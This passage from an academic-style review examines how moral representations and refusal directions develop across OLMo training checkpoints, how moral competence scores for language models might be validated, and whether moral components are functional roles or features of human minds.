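The order of the steps exactly matches the order of the last column. The tasks that could be solved from individual words came first, so the sequence may reflect only how the test sentences were built. Taken literally, the sequence would mean that OLMo recognized betrayal well before it recognized a scrambled sentence, which is unlike how children develop.

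In the context pairs, the action stays the same and a milder word decides whether it is good or bad, as when someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types of pair and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of their deciding words. In the finished model, the probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only the words.

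OLMo probably represents some moral meaning that depends on context. The probe might instead have learned which words are pleasant, since "humiliate" is unpleasant in any sentence. But in one type of pair, the better act can involve the less pleasant word, such as giving bread to a "hungry" stranger instead of a "wealthy" one, and the probe was at least 80% accurate whichever type was held out. In the early checkpoints, accuracy on held-out types rose from 55% before OLMo was trained to about 82% by step 9,000 and then stayed there.

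The relations between the foundations also formed early. In another study of the same checkpoints, Reblitz-Richardson measured the average cosine between the six foundations' directions. It rose from 0.06 before training to 0.31 at step 2,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, and was about 0.26 in the finished model. The probes were still improving as the cosine approached its peak, with accuracy rising from 87% to 97% between steps 2,000 and 5,000.

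OLMo may have first learned a general sense that a text is moral and later separated the foundations. That would be a kind of developmental pattern, though not one of Kohlberg's. But the later separation is small, and the early rise in cosine similarity is partly ambiguous, because random errors in the directions found by two probes make those directions look less alike. As the probes become more reliable, the cosine could rise even if the model's categories don't change.

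### What post-training changes

Reblitz-Richardson also tracked OLMo-3 7B across 25 checkpoints in pretraining and post-training. Directions from three collections of moral texts defined a three-dimensional moral subspace of the model's activations. After 1,000 steps, this subspace already had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its form at the end of pretraining, and the similarity later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering the similarity to 0.757. Later post-training barely changed it.

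A probe could detect moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 points, so post-training didn't erase what the model had learned. But a probe that always scores 100% can't show whether the model's grasp of morality improved. The rotation also may not be specific to morality, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to hold a conversation, which might rotate its directions for sport or grammar just as much.

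Most of OLMo-3's refusal mechanism, by contrast, seems to have developed during post-training. The direction that separates requests the model refuses from those it accepts had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the closest equivalent in the pretrained model. Unrelated directions with similar statistical properties rarely exceed 0.07, so the pretrained model had only a weak precursor. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, this precursor stabilized but came no closer to the final refusal direction.

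*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* supports the first half of this account in other model families. It compared seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models before and after post-training, and concluded that the arrangement of the moral foundations comes from pretraining and that post-training changes parts of it. This comparison covers more developers than the OLMo studies, but it includes only two points in each model's training, so it cannot show the order of events within pretraining.

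These studies suggest that models learn to recognize moral content before they learn to refuse harmful requests, much as a child knows that hitting is wrong before she can stop herself from doing it. But OLMo-3 learned to refuse later because its developer taught refusal later. If a developer mixed examples of refusal into the first week of pretraining, the order might well reverse.

### What a real sequence would require

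One ability is a stage on the way to another only if the later ability depends on the earlier one. For example, a model may have to track what a woman believed about a powder before it can excuse her for accidentally poisoning her friend with it. Researchers could test this by training copies of a small model, each with different texts left out of its training data.

| Text held back | If excusing accidents needs an understanding of beliefs | If one ability just tends to appear first |
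|---|---|---|
| Stories about false beliefs | Both abilities suffer | Only the understanding of beliefs suffers |
| Discussions of blame for accidents | Only excusing accidents suffers | Only excusing accidents suffers |

The first row is the most informative. Researchers couldn't remove every mention of beliefs from the training data, because beliefs come up in almost all fiction, but they could delay most of the relevant text and see whether the later ability is delayed too. They could also test whether refusal depends on moral knowledge by suppressing OLMo-3's moral subspace before post-training and checking whether the model can still learn to refuse.

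A small experiment by Reblitz-Richardson ran on a laptop, which shows that changing what a model reads early in training is practical. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of OLMo-2 1B from step 1,000, one on fables and fairy tales, one on statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Afterward, the best probe for moral content was 74% or 75% accurate in all three copies, so moral text gave no advantage over Darwin by this measure. The representation was more fragile in the copy trained on bare statements, where less random noise was enough to defeat the probe. This is weak evidence that models, like children, learn morality better from stories than from rules, because the copy trained on Darwin was no more fragile than the one trained on stories, and the gap between stories and statements was barely detectable after a correction for the size of the activations.

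The tests for each ability would also have to match in length, vocabulary and how much the wording hints at the answer. Otherwise, the ability with the easier test will seem to develop first. The abilities should also appear in the same order in models from different developers that were trained on text in different sequences. All the checkpoint results here come from the OLMo family, but checkpoints are also available for the Pythia and Amber models.

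The human order has to be specific enough that a model is unlikely to match it by chance. If models acquired abilities in a random order, two abilities would appear in the human order half the time, and four would do so one time in 24. Kohlberg's stages are a poor choice for this comparison because a model can imitate the language of any stage. Children's use of intention in moral judgment is a better choice because researchers can test it at every training checkpoint with short stories and simple verdicts.

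## How can a moral competence score for an AI system be validated?

Suppose a developer reports that its model scores 82 out of 100 for moral sensitivity. The score might be repeatable and still reflect reading comprehension, politeness or familiarity with the test. Validating it means gathering evidence about whether it measures moral sensitivity or one of these other things. Psychologists have standard checks for human tests, but most work badly for language models.

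| Check on a human test | Nearest counterpart in models | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Older children score higher | Later training checkpoints score higher | Almost every ability improves during training |
| People with a relevant diagnosis score lower | Models trained to misbehave score lower | Nobody can say what the training damaged without a valid test |
| Scores predict conduct | Scores predict behavior in simulated tasks | The simulated tasks need validating too |
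| Scores agree with established tests | Scores agree with other tests of models | Those tests are no better established |

Moral competence tests for humans have similar problems, but their designers could start from assumptions nearly everyone accepted, for example that adults usually reason better about fairness than six-year-olds. There is no similar agreement about which language models are morally better than others.

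### Networks and causes

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a test of something unobservable gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations. If a score measures moral sensitivity, models with higher scores should more often mention the false blood pressure entry when asked only to summarize the ward's records. The score should be less closely related to the verdicts they give after someone points out the entry. Each correct prediction supports both the test and the theory behind it, and a wrong one suggests a problem with the test, the theory or the study.

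A network of predicted relations can't support a score's validity if it fits any result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give someone electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt. Lin treats this as a reversal of the expected relation. But agreeableness includes compassion as well as compliance, so early disobedience could equally count as the predicted result. Researchers have to choose between such predictions before they see the results.

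Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter account in 2004. On their view, a test is valid if the attribute exists in whoever takes the test and differences in the attribute cause differences in the score. Height predicts vocabulary among children, but a tape measure isn't a vocabulary test, because learning words doesn't make a child taller.

It is unclear whether language models even have the attribute being tested. Lin points out that good test statistics can't settle this. A model's answers to an anxiety questionnaire could be stable and correlate with each other as expected, even if the model has nothing like anxiety. Similarly, a model might have no general ability to notice moral problems, only separate habits of flagging medical risks, insults and illegal requests. A "sensitivity" score would then be an average of those habits.

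Both accounts require a reliable score. A test's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.40 can't have a correlation above $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, a repeated test gives nearly the same score every time, so it is easy to overestimate the test's reliability. Rewording the test is a stricter check. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg, who reversed many of the models' moral preferences just by changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

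### Separating components from test formats

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether test scores reflect the attribute being measured or the method used to measure it. The researcher measures at least two attributes, each by at least two methods, and puts the correlations between all the scores in a multitrait-multimethod table. Suppose researchers test many models for moral sensitivity and moral judgment, measuring each with both multiple-choice questions and written reports that experts grade. The diagonal of their table would show each test's reliability.

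| | Sensitivity, multiple choice | Judgment, multiple choice | Sensitivity, written | Judgment, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
| Judgment, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.80 | | |
| Sensitivity, written | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | |
| Judgment, written | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The two sensitivity tests, which use different formats, correlate at only 0.30, while sensitivity and judgment tests that share a format correlate at 0.70. If the tests measured sensitivity and judgment well, the two sensitivity tests would correlate more strongly with each other than with the judgment tests. The scores mostly reflect how well each model handles the format.

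We can estimate how much the format matters by assuming that a score adds up independent contributions from the component ($c$), the format ($f$), something general that affects all four tests ($g$), and noise. If each contribution accounts for the same share of the variance in every test, then

$$c + g = 0.30 \qquad f + g = 0.70 \qquad g = 0.20$$

The component therefore explains 10% of the variance, the format 50%, and the general contribution 20%. The remaining 20% is noise. If tests that differed in both component and format had correlated at 0.30 instead of 0.20, the component's share would have been zero.

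The correlation between sensitivity and judgment scores can reflect the test formats rather than how models' moral abilities are structured. A researcher who tested both components with multiple-choice questions would see a correlation of 0.70 and might conclude that models have a single moral factor. If the researcher tested judgment with written reports instead, the correlation would be 0.20, and the researcher might conclude that the two components are separate.

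### Agreement with people

Most evaluations of models' moral competence compare the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of experts or online volunteers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations and found that 52 did this, while only 28 checked whether a model's judgments were consistent.

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) substantially changed the meaning of 30 of these scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes only one letter. They randomly assigned 374 American adults to rate either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both.

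| Change to the scenario | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him, then to "shave" him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully", then "rightfully", convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Closing an elevator door on an elderly "neighbor", then "mosquito" | −2.36, then 1.22 | −3.47, then −3.28 |
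| Setting traps to kill "stray cats", then "rats" | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new versions.

Even those lower figures overstate the models' performance. People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with their ratings of the new ones, so a system that ignored the changes and repeated people's original ratings would also have scored 0.54. GPT-4o-mini (0.53) and GPT-3.5 (0.46) scored below that. Llama 3.1 70B (0.64) and Centaur (0.61), a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, scored only slightly above it.

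Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize by similarity of wording, not of meaning. That conclusion is too strong for Llama, whose ratings moved by 1.18 points on average, about half as far as people's (2.20). All four models are also old or small, and newer ones may well notice differences in meaning that these missed. But the study still shows that agreement with people's ratings is weak evidence of moral competence, which differs from moral performance in requiring a model to respond to the details that make an act right or wrong. GPT-4o-mini often missed those details, although it matched people's ratings almost perfectly on the original scenarios.

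### New cases and irrelevant details

In a 2026 road map for better tests, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations to deal with the facsimile problem. Adversarial tests use unfamiliar cases in which a model can't easily guess the expected answer. One of the researchers' examples involves a complicated family relationship created by artificial insemination, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at co-author Joshua May's university.

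They also want researchers to vary many details of each case, only some of which matter morally. Lying to your spouse becomes more acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if you tell it on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, so a competent model's judgment should change only with the party. The models that Schröder and colleagues tested often failed to respond to relevant changes, and those in Oh and Demberg's study responded to irrelevant ones.

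Such tests can be much more informative than a comparison of average answers. Suppose that a competent model handles a pair of cases correctly 90% of the time, and one that only imitates moral talk does so 50% of the time. If a model gets ten independent pairs right, the result favors competence by

$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.50}\right)^{10} \approx 357$$

to one. The pairs have to be new and genuinely different, though. If all ten use the same template, the model may need only one trick, and once the cases are public they can enter its training data. Someone also has to decide which details are morally relevant, and cultures disagree about this. Haas and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

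The main limitation for the question of components is that we can't tell from a wrong answer what caused it. A model that condemns the lie about the party may have overlooked the party, or noticed it and given it too little weight.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities. They divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and recognizing what further information would help. Six models and a group of ordinary people answered a question about each ability for 12 published vignettes. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the ordinary people on any ability, and several did better.

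In a second experiment, the researchers removed morally loaded words from 12 new stories and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying those features.

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but the differences were modest. Their statistical model gives each source of answers a skill value $\beta$, with ordinary people at zero, and the probability that an assessor prefers a model's answer to the human one is

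$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

At identifying relevant features, the best model on the published vignettes was GPT-4o, which scored 0.33, winning 58% of comparisons with human answers. The worst on the new stories was Claude, which scored −0.35, winning 41%. The human answers were the best of several for each story, so a model could lose to them without being worse than a typical person.

The stories were new, contained distractions and used more neutral language than the published vignettes, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the models' difficulty. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also rewrote the stories, which may have given it an advantage. A better comparison would present the same new stories with and without the distractions, and would use several prompts because rewording alone can change a model's answers.

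The method also failed a standard check for tests of people, which is whether experts outscore non-experts. Professional philosophers answered the questions in the second experiment and did no better than the ordinary people on any of the five abilities. Kilov and colleagues take this to mean that the two groups reasoned about equally well. We would also expect this result if the assessors, who were ordinary people themselves, couldn't recognize better moral reasoning.

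Claude's results are slight evidence that the five abilities are separate components. Claude fell well behind at identifying features (−0.35) and weighing them (−0.34), but not significantly at reaching a conclusion (−0.10). However, the same assessors rated all five abilities from the same set of answers, and each answer built on the ones before it, so an overall impression of quality could affect every score. Kilov and colleagues say they didn't design the study to measure correlations between the abilities.

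### Tests of coherence

Some researchers avoid needing a human standard by testing whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for transitivity. If a model judges act A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C. Otherwise no ranking of the acts could explain its choices.

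Researchers asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including loyalty, sanctity and care for people's physical welfare, and each model compared all 21 possible pairs of principles. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model instead of sampling answers.

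In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices all fitted a single ranking. Every choice was at least 90% probable in only eight of these sets. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might be drawing at random from several rankings, as a system that represented several moral outlooks might. Only 13 sets passed that test.

The researchers describe this structure as partial and unstable, but it is far more than chance would produce. A set of 21 choices has $2^{21}$ (about 2.1 million) possible outcomes, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking of seven acts. Random choices would therefore fit a ranking about 0.24% of the time, compared with the observed 60%.

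But the structure doesn't have to be moral. A model that always chose the first option would be perfectly transitive if the researchers drew the pairs from a list in a fixed order. Something similar seems to have happened with Grok at the fourth level of severity. Its choices fitted a ranking whichever way round the options appeared, but the two rankings disagree about 18 of the 21 pairs because Grok favored the same position both times, regardless of which act was there.

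Averaging can also make incoherent choices look coherent. This made-up example gives the probability that a model calls the first act worse than the second.

| | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options in one order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Options reversed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With the options in either order, the choices form a cycle, but the averages rank A worst, then B, then C. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models produced a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. These rankings could reflect real tendencies, because averaging over both orders cancels any preference for the option in one position, but they may predict individual choices poorly.

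Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested coherence in simulated work. Nine models had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without authorization, recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and disclose details of a company's data policy. The researchers scored four properties:

- **Stability:** paraphrasing the situation doesn't change the decision.
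- **Monotonicity:** as the stakes rise, the model becomes steadily more likely to act, steadily less likely, or neither.
- **Decisiveness:** the model doesn't split its decisions evenly when it faces the same situation repeatedly.
- **Pareto viability:** if everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authorities permit it, the model chooses that option.

Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the change exceeded 50 points in at least one dilemma. A 99-point change is hard to justify, but it would still be useful to test how much the same paraphrases change people's decisions.

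The overall competence score is less convincing. It is the geometric mean of the scores for the four properties, so a serious fault in one may lower it only a little. In the data policy dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Pareto score of 0.43, meaning it chose the option everyone preferred only about 72% of the time. Its overall score of 0.81 was still the highest of the nine models.

A high score doesn't require moral ability either. A simple program could score perfectly on the chemical leak scenario by doing what the engineer asked unless someone told it that the danger had passed. Libert and colleagues report that several smaller models did well on it by consistently deferring to the engineer, however serious the leak was.

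If the overall score measured one competence, models that did well in one dilemma should tend to do well in the others. The three correlations between dilemmas, calculated from the published scores, are −0.58, −0.34 and 0.38. Nine models are too few to rule out a positive relation, but these correlations are not evidence of one. Libert and colleagues consider two explanations. Changes in wording might disrupt a model's stable moral policy, or the model might have no underlying policy. In the second case, Borsboom's existence condition would fail because there would be nothing for the score to measure.

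Even judging coherence depends on a moral assumption about whether a model should draw on one ranking or several. Haas and colleagues want widely used models to accommodate several sets of moral commitments. A model that did this by drawing on several rankings would count as coherent under Wasson and colleagues' mixture test, but Libert and colleagues would mark it down for indecision.

### What a component score should have to show

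In Lin's framework, the evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) turns this framework into six stages, from defining the claim to reporting its limits. A model that only sorts texts for a researcher has to be accurate and reliable. A claim that a model shows a psychological pattern also needs evidence about how it produces its answers, how the items relate to each other, and how the scores relate to other measures. Lin requires interventions such as ablation only for claims that a model works like a human mind.

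That standard is too lenient for component scores, because saying that sensitivity and judgment are separate in a model is a claim about how it produces its answers, even if it works nothing like a person. To test that claim, researchers need to intervene on one component and check whether the other changes.

One of Lin's other requirements would make validation circular. *From Prompts to Constructs* holds that valid measures for models should reproduce the expected human structure, so that, for example, answers to questions about extraversion correlate. If researchers discarded every test that failed to show human components, the remaining tests would be bound to show them. Lin's recommendation to develop "computational analogs" avoids this problem. Researchers could define sensitivity by its role, bringing up moral problems that nobody has mentioned, and leave open what else it correlates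 with in a model.

A sensitivity test should also include cases where nothing is wrong, because a model can otherwise score well by flagging a problem every time, as with R-Judge. Lin describes a test of recognizing social blunders on which Llama 2 70B outscored people and GPT-4. It apparently did so by nearly always answering that the speaker didn't know something, and it failed to adjust when the story implied that the speaker did.

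The score should then predict behavior that played no part in building the test, such as whether a model mentions an undisclosed conflict of interest while summarizing a grant application. It should do so better than the judgment score does. Suppose the sensitivity score correlates with this behavior at 0.50, the judgment score at 0.60, and the two scores with each other at 0.70. The extra share of variance that the sensitivity score explains is

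$$\frac{(0.50 - 0.60 \times 0.70)^2}{1 - 0.70^2} = 0.013$$

The sensitivity score adds only about 1% to the variance in behavior that the judgment score already explains, even though it correlates with the behavior at 0.50. With a correlation of 0.70, it would have added 15%.

Finally, the score should change when researchers intervene on the component it measures, but not when they intervene on other components. If both tests use nursing cases, the researchers could predict such results before running the tests.

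| Intervention | Sensitivity score | Judgment score |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to find unmentioned problems in factory logs | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Train it to give correct verdicts on factory problems that someone has pointed out | Stays about the same | Rises |
| Tell it to sound morally serious | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |

These experiments directly address Borsboom's requirement that the attribute cause the score, but researchers also need evidence that the training improved sensitivity and didn't just teach the model to do well on the test. A second measure in a different format can provide that evidence. If the multiple-choice score rises but the model still overlooks the false entry when it summarizes the ward's records, the training probably only taught it to do well on the multiple-choice test.

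Researchers would have to repeat much of this work for each new version of a model, because an update can change its answers to the same prompts. They would also need fresh cases, since a developer could train the next version on the old ones.

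## Are moral components functional roles or features of human minds?

A moral component could be a role that many different mechanisms can fill, or a feature of human minds that a language model can only imitate. If a model passed every test of moral sensitivity researchers can devise, mentioning false entries, skipped safety checks and undisclosed conflicts of interest unprompted, a critic might still deny that it is morally sensitive, because nothing inside it resembles what happens in a nurse who is troubled by what she has seen. More testing wouldn't settle this, because the critic and the testers disagree about what a moral component is.

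### Jobs and natural kinds

A clock can run on a pendulum, a spring or a quartz crystal, and it is a clock because it keeps time. In *Psychological Predicates* (1967), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that mental states are also defined by their role, meaning what causes them and what they cause. An octopus has a very different nervous system from a person, yet both seem to feel pain, so pain is unlikely to be one particular physical state. Jerry Fodor made a related point about whole sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economists can state laws about payments, although coins, banknotes and checks have nothing physically interesting in common. Philosophers use the term multiple realization for cases like these, where physically different things belong to the same kind.

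If moral components are functional roles, a language model could have them without neurons or hormones. Multiple realization shows only that this is possible, because a system that could fill a role, such as keeping time, may not actually fill it.

The critic instead has natural kinds in mind. These are categories that science discovers, such as gold, whose members are alike in ways that support predictions. *We're All Connected* (Stich, 2011) gives the standard example of how such a discovery can overrule ordinary usage. People once called whales fish, but biologists found that the two belong to very different kinds.

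Many natural kinds have no single defining property. Richard Boyd described them as homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Most birds have feathers, lay eggs and fly because of common descent and similar development, but a penguin is still a bird although it can't fly. If moral sensitivity is a cluster held together by a human mechanism, then a model that notices false records may resemble a morally sensitive person only as a whale resembles a fish, with a different mechanism behind the similarity. Boyd's theory doesn't require the mechanism to be human, so a critic who says it must be needs a separate argument.

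The choice between these readings affects what we can predict. If a nurse notices the false entry, we can guess a lot about her from our experience of other people. She will probably feel uneasy, remember the patient and watch her colleague more closely next week. With a model, we can rely only on the effects that researchers have included in the role and tested.

### Moral sensitivity under both readings

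To treat moral sensitivity as a functional role, we have to specify its inputs, outputs and effects on other states. The table does this for the nurse and for a model that a hospital has asked to summarize the ward's records.

| Part of the role | The nurse | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | She sees a colleague write down a reading that nobody took | The record has a reading from 2 p.m., when the patient was away having an X-ray |
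| Immediate result | She realizes that the patient could be harmed | An internal state represents the possible harm |
| Effect on judgment | She considers whether she ought to report it | It considers whether the problem belongs in the summary |
| Effect on attention | She looks at the colleague's other entries | It checks the other readings from that shift |
| What cancels the concern | She learns that an automatic monitor took the reading | A later note explains that the X-ray staff took the reading |
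| Output | She raises the matter | It mentions the problem, although nobody asked |

To fill the role, a model would have to do more than produce the output in the last row. The state that represents the harm should also prompt the model to check other readings, and fade when the model reads the explanation. If researchers suppressed that state, the model should stop raising the problem unprompted but still judge it correctly when someone points it out.

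A human-kind theorist would say that this leaves out most of what happens in the nurse. Her realization comes with a feeling that grew out of years of being hurt, hurting others and being told off for it. Stich and Chandra Sripada proposed one mechanism, in which people acquire norms from those around them and store them in a kind of database, and breaches trigger emotions that help to produce moral judgments. Freire and colleagues likewise distinguish a strong sense of moral competence, which requires the capacity for motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and argue that current models lack it.

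It is unclear how much the missing emotion matters. May and Kumar (2018) report in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion* that research shows both reasoning and emotion influence moral judgment, but that how central emotion is remains an open question. Some of emotion's influence also doesn't improve moral judgment. In one experiment that Stich describes, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust at the word "often". Many of them then condemned a student representative who "often" picked discussion topics that appealed to both professors and students. Later research has found such effects to be small at best, and a model without them would be no worse at moral judgment.

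Other parts of the human response are useful. The nurse's unease may keep her from forgetting the patient when the ward gets busy. A functionalist can add this to the role by requiring the agent to keep track of the problem until someone deals with it. A model might do this by keeping a note of unresolved problems. The human-kind theorist would still deny that the note is unease, even though it would protect the patient.

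### Is moral judgment one kind of thing?

The human-kind reading assumes that people have the kind in question. Philosophers have examined this assumption most closely for moral judgment, starting from the distinction young children draw between moral and conventional rules. The psychologist Elliot Turiel asked children whether an act was wrong, whether it would be wrong in other places and at other times, and whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Children typically answered yes to all three questions for harmful acts in the schoolyard, but only to the first for breaches of convention. The answers seemed to form the sort of cluster that Boyd described.

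In *Moral judgment as a natural kind* (2015), Kumar uses this research to argue that moral judgment is one kind. He proposes that people who judge something morally wrong think of the wrong as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. He also argues that moral judgment figures in psychological generalizations, which is a usual sign of a natural kind. For example, people are more likely to say that someone caused a side effect intentionally if they think the side effect is bad.

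The four features in the cluster don't always occur together. In research by Kelly and colleagues that Stich describes, some participants judged that a harmful act outside the schoolyard would be acceptable if an authority permitted it, or that it wouldn't have been wrong in another country or period. Kumar replies that the evidence about authority is much weaker than the rest, and that a judgment with only some of the features can be more or less moral, just as an activity can be more or less a game. This defense is reasonable because Boyd's clusters allow exceptions, but if exceptions were common enough, there would be no cluster to explain.

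In *Are moral judgments unified?* (2014), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley consider six things that moral judgments might have in common: content, how they feel, force, form, function and brain mechanisms. They conclude that none of these unites moral judgments, and recommend studying smaller, carefully defined groups of judgments. In *The Disunity of Morality* (2017), Sinnott-Armstrong compares morality to memory. Psychologists once thought that memory was one thing, but they now study separate abilities, such as remembering that a bat is a mammal, remembering seeing a bat yesterday and remembering how to ride a bike.

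Differences between brain mechanisms wouldn't by themselves refute Kumar. Payments involve many physical processes and still follow economic laws, so moral judgments could involve many brain processes and still serve one psychological function. But because Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley also reject a common function, a functionalist has to identify the function that all moral judgments share.

Researchers have to decide which judgments are moral before they can find out what moral judgments share. *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem* (Stich, 2024) shows that they decide this in very different ways. The table compares the questions in four well-known tests.

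| Does the test ask... | Turiel | Shweder | Haidt | Nichols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether the act would be wrong at other times? | Yes | No | No | No |
| whether it would be wrong if an authority allowed it? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| how serious or bad it is? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| whether the person should be punished? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Haidt used his test to argue that Turiel had defined morality too narrowly, because some people morally condemn acts that harm nobody, such as eating the family dog after a car has killed it. But Edouard Machery and Stich argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2022) that Turiel's definitions are best read as describing whatever his own test picks out. If so, a result from a different test doesn't refute them.

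Asking people directly whether an issue is moral doesn't solve the problem. When Wright and colleagues had people sort 40 issues into moral and nonmoral, 10% called rape nonmoral and 72% said the same of the death penalty. The instructions defined a moral issue as one whose rightness or wrongness is "non-negotiable and objectively grounded", so some participants may have meant only that the death penalty is open to debate.

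Stich concludes that nothing is really a moral judgment and that the term has no use in cognitive science. He points out that better tests helped doctors detect Covid because there was a virus to detect, whereas there may be no single thing for tests of moral judgment to detect. His evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. He concedes that nobody has carefully compared the tests on the same judgments, so how far they disagree is partly a guess. Researchers can also clear up some of the confusion without giving up the term. For example, Berniūnas and colleagues later used Turiel's own test in non-Western societies and found that some harmless acts do produce the moral pattern of answers, as Haidt had claimed.

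### What disunity implies for models

If people's moral judgments come from several mechanisms, a critic can't argue that a model makes no moral judgments just because it lacks the human mechanism, since there is more than one. The critic has to name a particular mechanism, such as the emotional response to harm, and show that the judgments in question require it. That is hard to show even for people, because some offenders with psychopathy seem to recognize moral wrongs despite their blunted emotions. Anyone who counts these offenders' verdicts as moral judgments can't exclude a model's verdicts just because the model feels nothing.

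Disunity also makes success harder to generalize. A model might judge physical harm much as people do but handle dishonesty differently, so evidence about one wouldn't carry over to the other. Memory is similarly divided. A language model can state that a bat is a mammal and can use what someone told it earlier in the conversation, but it has no memory of seeing a bat. Asking whether it has human memory would hide these differences, and asking whether it has human moral judgment may do the same.

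Still, disunity doesn't justify calling just anything a moral component. Several human mechanisms could be real and important without forming a single kind, and a model might lack all of them. The debate is also about judgment, so it leaves open whether moral sensitivity is a single kind in people.

### Do loosely described roles fit anything?

Critics of functionalism object that a loosely described role will fit almost anything, so we learn nothing by finding it in a language model. For example, a smoke alarm would have moral sensitivity if that were just the ability to detect a danger to people and alert them without being asked.

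Putnam himself later took this objection to an extreme, claiming in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite program. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If we label them "noticing", "judging" and "reporting", then on his view the rock has gone through the same steps as the nurse. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels describe only what did happen. A system that really carries out a program would have gone through different steps if its input had been different, whereas the rock would have warmed in the same way whether or not the record was false.

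Researchers who search inside language models face a practical version of the problem. Suppose that a model has 10,000 internal features, each equally likely to be on or off in any test case, and that a researcher wants one that is on in six cases with a moral problem and off in six without. The number that will match all 12 cases by luck is, on average,

$$\frac{10{,}000}{2^{12}} \approx 2.4$$

The researcher will probably find a "moral sensitivity feature" even if the model has no such thing. But the role also includes causal relations, such as what should happen when researchers suppress the feature or give the model an innocent explanation. If a feature that matched by chance had a 50% chance of passing each of five such checks, the expected number of false matches would fall from 2.4 to 2.4/32, or about 0.08.

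Causal relations therefore answer the objection, provided that researchers choose them in advance. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Nicholas Southwood's article rather than the encyclopedia entry of the same title, distinguishes moral from conventional judgments by the role that social practices play in grounding them. This suggests a causal relation that would help to separate moral concern from mere rule-following. A researcher could tell the model that everyone on this ward makes up readings. If the model's concern depends on the danger to the patient, that concern should persist, whereas a concern about the ward's dress code should disappear if everyone ignores the code.

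Researchers can also define a role in too much detail. If the role includes a racing pulse, only creatures with hearts can fill it, and functionalism becomes the human-kind reading. A sensible rule is to include a relation only if the role would be filled less well without it, though this won't always give a clear answer. In the parallel debate about whether a machine could be conscious, Freire and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of the physical detail is necessary. The difficulty is smaller for moral sensitivity, because researchers can observe whether a model overlooks a patient in danger.

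### Components found in model data

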